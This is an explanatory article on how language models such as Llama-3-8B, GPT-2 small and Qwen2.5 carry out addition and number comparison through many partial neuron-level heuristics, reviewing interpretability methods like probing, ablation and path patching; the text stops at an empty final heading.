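# How language models add and compare numbers through several partial mechanisms at once

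## The parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. Given "36+59=", many models produce 95 without writing out any steps or using a calculator. They learned to do this while training on text, without being programmed to add. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by what its internal parts compute, have traced how models produce these answers. They have mostly found several partial mechanisms working on the same sum. Some determine the last digit and others the approximate size, but none computes the whole answer.

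Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use "226-68=" as the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and this subtraction is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### From tokens to logits

The network receives text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, a freely downloadable model that Meta released in 2024, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The prompt is therefore four tokens long (226, the minus sign, 68, the equals sign), and the answer, 158, is one token, so the model must do the whole calculation in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input tokens to a prediction of the next token. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose three Llama-3 models for this reason. Other models split numbers into digits. Gemma 4, the Google model that Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and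 colleagues (2026) examined in *Beyond the Readout*, would produce 1, then 5, then 8, with a forward pass for each. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for such models, since the column method that people learn at school requires separate digits.

Llama-3-8B is a transformer, a stack of 32 layers, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part. At every token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as a shared memory that encodes little more than the token at that position at the bottom of the stack and contains the prediction by the top.

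The numbers 226 and 68 are at separate positions, but the model has to produce the answer at the last position, the equals sign. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains separate units called heads, and few of them matter for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues found that each important head copies information from a single position, either an operand's or the operator's, to the last position.

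The MLPs then work on what has arrived. An MLP neuron has two vectors attached to it. One is a pattern that the neuron compares with the residual stream, and the closeness of the match sets how strongly the neuron fires. The other is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to its firing. With H for the firing strength and V for the fixed vector, the output of the MLP is

$$y = \sum_i H_i V_i$$

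The model's last matrix turns the residual stream at the equals sign into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. Apart from a rescaling just before it, this matrix step is linear, so we can calculate how much a late neuron adds directly to the logit of 158. We multiply the neuron's activation by the dot product of its fixed output vector and the matrix's vector for 158.

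Each component of a language model can only add to the logits, not override what the others add, so arithmetic naturally takes the form of a sum of many small contributions. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding to an answer's logit multiplies its odds, and a few weak contributions to the same answer can make it much more likely. As an invented example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of every answer from 150 to 180, another adds 3 to every answer from 155 to 164, and a third adds 3 to every answer ending in 8. Only 158 receives all three contributions, for a total of 9, even though no single neuron favors it over every other answer. If the 1,001 candidates from 0 to 1,000 are otherwise equal, 158 has a probability of about 51%, against 2.6% for each of its closest rivals. If each neuron adds 5 instead of 3, the probability of 158 rises to about 93%.

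### Three explanations of a correct answer

A model that answers an addition problem with 158 could have memorised the answer. Only about half a million additions using Llama-3-8B's number tokens have a sum of 1,000 or less, and eight billion parameters could plausibly store that many. If the model relied on a memorised table, it should solve problems that appeared in its training text and fail on the rest. Removing the components that store one entry should break that problem without affecting neighbouring ones.

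A general algorithm, such as column addition with carrying, should do as well on new problems as on familiar ones. Damaging one of its steps should affect only the problems that need that step, so removing the carry should make every sum that needs a carry wrong and leave the others correct. An algorithm can still fail on some inputs. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes Quirke and Barez's analysis of a one-layer transformer that performs five-digit addition but fails on edge cases such as 77778+22222.

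If a model used many partial rules, or heuristics, each would behave like the invented neurons above, raising the logits of all answers that fit some pattern in the inputs. The model would get most new problems right, because the rules apply to numbers whether or not that exact pair occurred in training, but only when the rules together raised the correct answer's logit enough. Removing one rule should hurt the problems that fit its pattern more than the others, and should seldom reduce accuracy to zero, since other rules still raise the correct answer's logit. Nikankin and colleagues favour this explanation for Llama-3-8B.

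These explanations overlap. Column addition relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and a heuristic is a memorised fact about a whole class of problems. For most models, nobody outside the company that trained them can say which sums the training text contained, so the prediction about unseen problems is hard to test cleanly and most of the evidence has to come from ablation.

### Four ways to look inside

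A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test whether it contains a particular piece of information. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and position of Llama-3-8B to choose the right answer out of 1,000. The probes were highly accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it at that moment. In Gemma 4, Juan and colleagues isolated 13 directions of the residual stream from which they could identify the number 75.5% of the time, against 5% by chance. Changing those directions barely altered the digit that the model was about to print, but it did affect the digit after that.

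Ablation tests for use. The researcher switches a component off, or fixes it at its average, and watches what the model loses. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, set the output of all attention in Llama-3-8B to zero from some layer to the top while the model added three-digit numbers. With attention off from layer 18 upward, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or better. With attention off from layer 17, it fell to roughly zero. By layer 18, then, everything needed for the sum had reached the last position. (Yan's prose puts layer 17 on the safe side as well, which the reported accuracies contradict, so the boundary is uncertain by one layer.)

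Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. Run "21+17=" and store what one MLP layer writes at the last position; then run "226-68=" and swap the stored activity in. If probability moves from 158 towards 38, that layer carries something that decides the answer. The usual score averages two relative changes,

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

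where P is the probability before the swap and P* the probability after it. The choice of the second prompt matters a good deal. This pair differs in both operands and in the operator, so a high score cannot show which of them the layer carries.

Having found the components that seem to matter, researchers want to know whether they have found enough of them. Such a subset is a circuit, and its faithfulness is the fraction of the full model's performance that it reproduces when everything else sits at its average:

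$$F = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{everything ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{everything ablated}}$$

If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.6, faithfulness is 0.5. Nikankin and colleagues report 0.96 for their circuit in Llama-3-8B, averaged over the four operations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the circuit keeps most of the MLPs. Performance in the formula is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, which can stay close to 1 even when a wrong answer has the highest logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of answers are right. Studies also differ in what they count as "everything else". Naganna and colleagues left all the attention heads and all the layers before 16 untouched, so their scores apply only to the late MLPs. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits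 Dissociated in LLMs?* that a circuit can score below 0 or above 1, so faithfulness is not a true percentage.

### The flow of information that Stolfo and colleagues found

Much of this research starts from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). The researchers patched GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, layer by layer and position by position on questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". The parts that stood out were the first MLP at the positions of the two operands and, at the last position, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. They interpreted this to mean that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs turn them into a result.

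A high patching score alone does not show that a layer carries the result, because a layer that merely passes the operands along would also score high. A second experiment therefore used pairs of prompts that share an answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. With these pairs, a component that carries operands should still have an effect, and one that carries the result should have almost none. The late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale), measured at the last position, fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the result was held fixed, while the effect of attention hardly changed. Two-operand questions gave the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B (43.2% to 5.8%) and LLaMA-7B (36.1% to 7.5%), although the LLaMA test covered only one-digit answers because its tokenizer splits digits.

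The late MLPs mattered less when GPT-J could produce a number without calculating it. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to retrieve a number already in the prompt, and 4.2% for facts such as the capital of a country.

Stolfo and colleagues located where the computation happens but did not determine what the late MLPs do with two operands. They also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which was poor at questions with three operands, on a small set of them until it got about 40% right. The late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. Some of this increase must have come from something other than writing the result, because the share also rose, from 6.7% to 13.6%, with the result held fixed.

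### Pathway weight

A mechanism's share can also rise because everything else shrank. Any claim about how mechanisms change during training therefore needs a definition that distinguishes this case from growth in the mechanism itself.

A pathway is a chain of components that computes one partial property of the answer, such as its last digit or its rough size. Its pathway weight is the share of accuracy, or of the correct answer's logit lead over wrong answers, that depends on it. The lead is used because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the model's output probabilities. Suppose a last-digit pathway and a rough-size pathway each add 2 to the correct answer's lead early in training, and later add 3 and 9. The last-digit pathway's contribution has grown by half, but its weight has fallen from 50% to 25%. If it had stayed at 2 while the rough-size pathway shrank to 1, its weight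 would have risen to 67%. Shares alone therefore don't show whether a pathway's contribution has grown or shrunk. Determining that requires measuring its absolute contribution at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

Measuring by logit and measuring by accuracy can also give very different results. Each of the three invented neurons for 158 supplies a third of the logit. Removing the neuron for answers ending in 8 leaves the ten answers from 155 to 164 tied, and removing the one for 155 to 164 leaves 158, 168 and 178 tied. But if the neuron for 150 to 180 is removed, 158 still wins outright, so that neuron contributes nothing as measured by accuracy. Shares of accuracy therefore need not add up to 100%, and a pathway that seems to contribute nothing may be a backup for others.

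### Which models researchers have traced

Nearly all the detailed tracing has been done on models from 2019 to 2024: GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, the Llama series, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which learned features influenced which. Patching and ablation require access to a network's inner activity, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models, so new studies keep using older models. In 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, was still studying Llama-3.1-8B, and Kisako and colleagues used that model along with Gemma-2-2B and the somewhat newer Qwen3 family.

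Searches up to October 2026 found no published study tracing single-step arithmetic through a frontier model from that year, though one may exist. The closest is the work of Juan and colleagues on Gemma 4, a small 2026 model with 12 billion parameters, which gives some reason for caution about applying older results to newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions of the residual stream that best fit a periodic code for numbers (one that stores remainders, such as the last digit) recovered 84% of the effect of swapping one answer for another, but the 11 best such directions in Gemma 4 recovered 23%.

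## Comparing two years in GPT-2 small

Comparing numbers is easier to trace than adding them, because many answers can be right. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and recorded which two digits it predicted next. Any number above 32 makes sense. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, is poor at most mathematics, but its top prediction on this task was always a valid year.

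The sentences used 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the answer is a single token. The researchers left out years that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as 1700. They scored the model by its probability difference. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p is the probability of each two-digit answer y, this is

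$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

This score runs from -1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score without using the start year, so the researchers also checked for a sharp cutoff. They subtracted the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. The difference averaged 0.060, which is small because GPT-2 spreads its probability over many years. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because GPT-2 has learned roughly how long wars and pilgrimages last.

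### From the start year to the late MLPs

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes a component's effect along one chosen route, for example from the MLP in layer 10 straight to the logits. Ordinary activation patching changes the component's effect on everything after it. The replacement prompts were the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. A component that receives 1701 in place of 1732 raises the logits of all years after 01, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32, so the score drops if that component matters.

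The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the logits. The last four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), contributed most. These relied on one another and on seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. To test the circuit, the researchers gave the true start year only to its connections and fed the 01 prompts to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 0.727, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the full model's (dividing the two scores gives 89.0%). In the reverse test, with the 01 prompts inside the circuit and the true year everywhere else, it was -0.366, so the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. The 89.5% isn't directly comparable with the faithfulness score for Llama-3-8B, because it doesn't subtract a fully ablated baseline and because the rest of GPT-2 received a misleading year.

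At the last position, the seven heads attend to the token 32. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the model's final matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens they made more likely. The start year's token, 32, scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Since 32 is a wrong answer here, the heads only pass on the start year, and the MLPs must do the comparison and raise the scores of later years.

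The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above the start year. The MLP in layer 11 raises the logits of only about the first 50 of those years, which limits the length of the war the model predicts. The MLP in layer 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

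When the researchers projected the activity that reaches these MLPs onto two dimensions, the start years lined up in order along a curve, like points on a number line. But removing those dimensions barely changed the model's performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 0.817 to 0.647. So it's unclear how much GPT-2 uses this ordering.

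### No single neuron makes the comparison

Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP separately. Patching most neurons made almost no difference. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years in the century whatever the start year is. That helps when the start year is 1732, but it cannot determine where the cutoff should be. The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the others.

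No single neuron could make the comparison alone. When a neuron fires more strongly, its effects on the years' logits all grow by the same factor, but the correct pattern across the years depends on the start year.

A sum of fixed shapes can still produce a cutoff that moves with the start year. In an invented example, three neurons have thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. Each fires only when the start year is at or above its threshold, and then adds 2 to the logit of every year above that threshold. When the start year is 1745, the first two neurons fire. Years from 21 to 40 gain 2 and years from 41 to 99 gain 4, so the highest step begins at 41. When the start year is 1765, all three fire and the highest step begins at 61. Both cutoffs are a few years too early, but more neurons with thresholds in between would bring them closer to the start year.

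The real neurons are messier than this, but the ten most important ones in layer 10 together roughly compute greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the logits rise consistently between the start year and the year after it. The other late MLPs also spread the computation over many neurons.

### Other prompts that use the circuit

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should also work on prompts that aren't about wars. Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts and measured how much of GPT-2's behaviour the original circuit reproduced.

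| Prompt | What GPT-2 predicts | Share reproduced by the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good, starting at 17YY dollars | Higher prices, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
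| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | GPT-2 relies on other components |

For the list of rising numbers, GPT-2 also used the MLP in layer 7 and two more heads. Adding them brought the share to 90.3%.

The two failures are more informative than the successes. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, but GPT-2 runs the same circuit and predicts a later year. Damaging the circuit improves its answers here. In the last prompt, greater-than is the right operation, but GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit. GPT-2 seems to have a working mechanism for "later than" but only a crude way of detecting when it applies. Even after short lists of random numbers, it uses the circuit and mostly predicts numbers higher than the last one.

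This makes it hard to say whether GPT-2 has learned a rule or memorised a table. The late MLPs could store, for each start year, which two-digit tokens are larger, and path patching would give much the same results. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. I think that's fair. The circuit carries over to prices, which a store of facts about wars would not do, but the model has no matching ability for "less than".

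### Goodfire's replication

Path patching takes a lot of work, and a researcher has to design the replacement prompts. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers tried a more automatic method on the same model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder had 589,824 features across the 12 layers. They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers. They then checked how those features behaved with about 100 other start years.

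The most influential group of features does favour large numbers. The top feature for the answer 18 promotes years above 12, especially those above 60, but it does this almost regardless of the start year, so it would also wrongly promote 62 after 1790. Other features are much narrower than anything Hanna and colleagues described. One is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. Another affects the answer only when the start year is 11, which makes it look like an entry in a lookup table. One influential feature pushes in the wrong direction, promoting small years after small start years.

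Some of the transcoder's features have little to do with comparison. One boosts even-numbered answers when the start year is odd, and in ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another boosts multiples of 5.

Goodfire found the same general kind of mechanism as Hanna and colleagues, partial preferences for ranges of years, but not the same parts. Some of the difference probably comes from the method. Choosing features on a single prompt about 1711 will favour ones that respond to 11, and Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of GPT-2, with a reported token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire only calculated each feature's contribution to the logits separately, whereas Hanna and colleagues intervened on the model and also checked the sum of the contributions.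 I wouldn't treat the parity feature as part of how GPT-2 compares years until someone ablates it.

### 9.8 against 9.11

Features for even numbers or multiples of 5 do little harm here, but other associations can cause errors in a comparison. In 2024, chatbots became known for answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained to follow instructions.

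The study relied on a database describing every neuron in that model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had built it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* by training a language model to write the descriptions. Researchers can use it to look up what the neurons active on a question usually respond to. Transluce reported that the question about 9.8 and 9.11 activated neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. In a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers switched off neurons of this kind, the model gave the right answer.

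The switching-off experiment is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the mistake, but it is less certain what they represent. Choi and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions match a human expert's on automated metrics, but a neuron labelled "Bible verses" might respond to any numbering in which 11 follows 8, including software versions and section headings. Either interpretation fits a model that adds up contributions from whatever is active, whether or not it's relevant to the question.

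### Comparison in newer models

Larger models still make errors of this type when the numbers are written in different forms. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models they examined were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, also made many mistakes. Linear probes on the examined models' internal activity identified the larger number much more accurately, so these models had information that they mostly failed to use in their answers.

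Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a similar failure with units, using Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a person would convert one of them, but the models' behaviour looked more like a weighted combination of two cues, which number is larger (110) and which unit is larger (the metre). The models do well when both cues favour the same answer, but often fail when the cues conflict and the quantities are close.

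Sasaki and colleagues tested this by fitting simple linear formulas to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one length over the other. The true difference between the lengths (on a logarithmic scale) explained 69% of the variation in this preference. Knowing only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the figures were 2% and 76%. The 2% is weak evidence because the true difference hardly varies among such close pairs, but the 76% means that the model's errors follow the two cues closely. The researchers also swapped the parts of the model's activity that best encoded the two cues, and the answers shifted accordingly. Those parts had 512 dimensions each, so the experiment gives little information about which neurons are responsible.

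Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, did trace comparison down to neurons, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream then contains a sum,

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that turn each number into a distance along its direction. Moving the activity within this plane changes the model's answer predictably, which is causal evidence for an ordered code. Hanna and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-2 but couldn't establish it.

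Six neurons in layer 14 then make local comparisons or pick out local ranges, each responding only when the numbers fall in certain intervals. Six neurons in layer 15 combine their outputs into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. When the researchers altered the two numbers' codes but held these twelve neurons at their original activity, the answer changed much less.

A single neuron in Qwen can represent the complete comparison, unlike in GPT-2, because the two tasks require different outputs. GPT-2 has to spread probability over up to a hundred possible years, and no fixed output vector suits every start year. Qwen only has to choose between the first number and the second, so one direction is enough. Patching confirmed that Qwen computes a position. When the researchers copied activity from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the number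 in first place, rather than 60. Addition is more like the GPT-2 task in that the model has to choose among hundreds of possible answers.

Hindupur and colleagues worked only with numbers whose first digits differ, and they don't claim that the twelve neurons are necessary. Qwen may have other mechanisms that produce the same answer when these neurons fail.

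## Neurons that each apply a partial rule in Llama-3-8B

When Llama-3-8B completes "226-68=", its late MLPs have to raise the logit of 158 above those of a thousand other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues examined those MLPs one neuron at a time and concluded that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", an unordered set of many neurons, each of which raises the logits of all the answers that fit some simple pattern.

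### From whole layers to single neurons

The researchers started with activation patching, replacing the activation of one attention head or one MLP layer at a time, at one position. For each of the four operators, they drew 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They paired each prompt with a random one that had a different answer, and averaged the patching scores over the prompts. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they put no worked examples before the question, because a circuit found with examples might include components that only read them.

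Most of the MLPs mattered, but very few heads did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. (These average 0.95, slightly below the 0.96 that the paper reports.)

Three of the heads are used for all four operators. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When the researchers blocked everything that earlier heads could have brought to the positions these three read from, the circuit worked as well as before. So the heads carry information about 226 and 68 separately, and nothing has combined the two numbers yet. Layer 16, where the first operand is copied, is also the layer from which the probes could decode the answer. From there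 on, almost all the components that matter are MLPs.

Next, the researchers patched single neurons in those MLPs and found that only a few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 layers from layer 16 up, about 1.5% of each layer, and fixed the others at their average. Some layers may need fewer than 200. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B still got 86% of additions right with only 28 neurons active in the layer 18 MLP, compared with 95% for the intact model.

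The important neurons differ between operators, so each operator has its own list of 3,200. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of these neurons are unique to one operator. This probably overstates how much the lists differ. Their measure of overlap, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averages 54% for a pair of operators. Because the lists are the same length, this means about 70% of the neurons on one list are also on the other.

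Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right units to study, since a network can spread one concept over many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with grammar instead of arithmetic. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and about 200 neurons reproduced its choices almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity as more interpretable features, needed about as many features to do the same. This makes studying a Llama model neuron by neuron look more reasonable than it did in 2024.

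### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Nikankin and colleagues interpret MLP neurons as key-value pairs, following Geva and colleagues' *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). The key is the neuron's input pattern, and the value is its fixed output vector. If this interpretation holds for arithmetic, the key should match some numerical pattern in the problem, and the value should make the answers that fit that pattern more likely.

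To check the keys, the researchers recorded each important neuron's activity on problems with operands from 0 to 300 and plotted it as a square map, with one operand along each axis. Many maps had obvious patterns, such as stripes or bands. To check the values, they used the logit lens to see which number tokens each neuron's output vector raised most.

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires strongly on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226-68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 159. The paper calls this a direct heuristic because the neuron's firing depends on both operands and its output raises the logits of the matching answers.

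An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, and its output often contains information that later layers can use but doesn't raise the score of any plausible answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds when the second operand of a subtraction contains an 8, such as 68. The number tokens whose scores it raises most are 369, 271, 761 and 762, which have nothing obvious in common.

Some of this preparation happens in the first MLP, which adds information to each number at its own position before the model combines the numbers. One of its neurons fires for numbers ending in 8, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. The circuit remains highly faithful with about 1% of this layer's neurons.

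By looking through the maps, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies between two bounds | Subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a number such as 2, 5 or 13 | Multiplications involving a multiple of 13 |
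| Digit pattern | An operand or the answer, written with three digits, has certain digits in certain places | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the answer |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtractions such as 68-68, where the neuron raises 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions with the answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

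The modulo type covers divisors from 2 to 9, plus 11, 13 and 15. Rules about last digits, such as "ends in 8", count as digit patterns, even though ending in 8 is the same as leaving a remainder of 8 after division by 10. The neuron for multiples of 13 is surprisingly precise, since the ten numbers it raises most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13. A product is always a multiple of 13 if one of its factors is.

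Several heuristics fit 226-68=158 at once. The first operand is even and the second ends in 8. The answer is between 150 and 180, has a 5 in the tens place and ends in 8. Each neuron that fires for one of these heuristics slightly increases 158's lead over other answers, much as the three invented neurons did in the first section.

These labels describe when a neuron fires, but not how it can respond to an answer that the model hasn't produced yet. Rough size is easier to explain, because if the residual stream contains the sizes of both operands, a weighted sum of them gives the approximate difference. The last digit is harder because it starts again at 0 after every 9. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 has in effect already subtracted the last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues don't trace how it does so. This gap is large, because when Naganna and colleagues later labelled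 594 addition neurons in the same model with the same method, about 79% of the labels concerned the answer rather than the operands.

### Labelling 3,200 neurons

With 3,200 neurons for each operator, the researchers needed an automatic way of deciding which heuristic a neuron implements. Their procedure compares two lists of problems. One contains every problem that fits the heuristic; call its length k. The other contains the k problems on which the neuron is most active. The score is the share of problems that the lists have in common,

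$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{problems that fit} \cap \text{neuron's top } k \text{ problems}|}{k}$$

and a neuron gets the label if its score reaches 0.6. For direct heuristics, the procedure first multiplies the neuron's activity on each problem by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer. The second list then ranks problems by how much the neuron helps, so a neuron that fires on the right problems but raises the wrong numbers scores badly.

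One heuristic covers subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, 4,216 of the 45,451 possible subtractions fit it. A neuron gets this heuristic's label if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 subtractions it helps most have answers in that range. Many neurons get several labels.

The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers inspected the rest by hand and found no clear pattern.

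The 91% is less impressive for some heuristics than for others. If a neuron's activity had nothing to do with the heuristic, its score for answers between 150 and 180 would be about 0.09, so 0.6 is a demanding threshold. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score 0.5 on that heuristic, and one that was slightly more active for even numbers could pass 0.6. Nobody knows the neurons' true labels, so the researchers set the threshold by judging a sample of mistakes by eye. The labels therefore need a separate test, which ablation provides.

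### Switching the neurons off

In the first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic they took 100 correctly answered problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, and set every neuron with that label to zero. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. It fell less on the others. (The 95% is puzzling, because the model had answered all of these problems correctly. It matches the model's average accuracy over all problems.)

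Accuracy does not collapse when neurons are removed, for two reasons. First, many neurons do not fire for every problem their label covers. A neuron may fire for most even first operands but not for 226, so removing it does not affect 226-68. Second, each answer depends on several heuristics. If the neurons for "between 150 and 180" are removed, those for "ends in 8" and "5 in the tens place" still make 158 more likely, and their combined effect is often enough to produce the correct answer.

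This pattern fits poorly with a memorised table, where removing one entry should break only one problem. We should expect smaller accuracy losses on problems that don't match a neuron's label, since a neuron labelled for even first operands may also be labelled for some range of answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers took one problem at a time and removed neurons from all the heuristics that fit it, starting with the highest-scoring neurons. For 226-68, these include neurons for an even first operand and for answers between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much further than when the researchers removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. So we can use the labels to predict which neurons a particular answer depends on.

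The same experiment worked in the other three models Nikankin and colleagues studied. The effect was stronger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which are much worse at arithmetic. On this range of problems, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Both score higher on division (75% and 64%), but half of the valid division problems have 0 as their whole-number answer. Nikankin and colleagues also found that correct answers depended on such neurons at earlier checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

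The second experiment is weaker evidence against an algorithm than against a table. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, and many of those neurons directly raise that answer's logit. Removing them would lower the logit whatever procedure had activated them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that these neurons may be fragments of separate circuits for each digit, which would make the bag of heuristics more orderly than it looks.

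### Why some answers are wrong

With operands up to 300, Llama-3-8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions, whereas a sound algorithm for addition would always be right. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few neurons might have rules that match some problems, or the matching neurons might contribute too little to the correct answer.

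The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more fitting neurons on average, so a shortage doesn't explain the errors. They then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its output favoured that answer. The total was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong.

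They conclude that errors come mainly from weak promotion of the correct answer. That is plausible, but the difference was slight and the sample contained only 100 problems. The measurement also leaves out how strongly the neurons promote other answers, although the output depends on the correct answer's lead over them. If the last-digit neurons fire weakly or favour the wrong digit, the model can output a nearby number even though the total for the correct answer seems high enough. A better test would compare the neurons' contributions to the correct answer and to the number the model actually gave.

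Nikankin and colleagues point out that the heuristic types are categories people can recognise. The procedure can only find rules that someone thought to look for, so the unlabelled 9% may follow rules that nobody has thought of. They also note that Llama-3-8B may be unusually likely to rely on methods other than column-by-column addition, because it represents numbers such as 226 as single tokens.

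### Symbols, word problems and Python code

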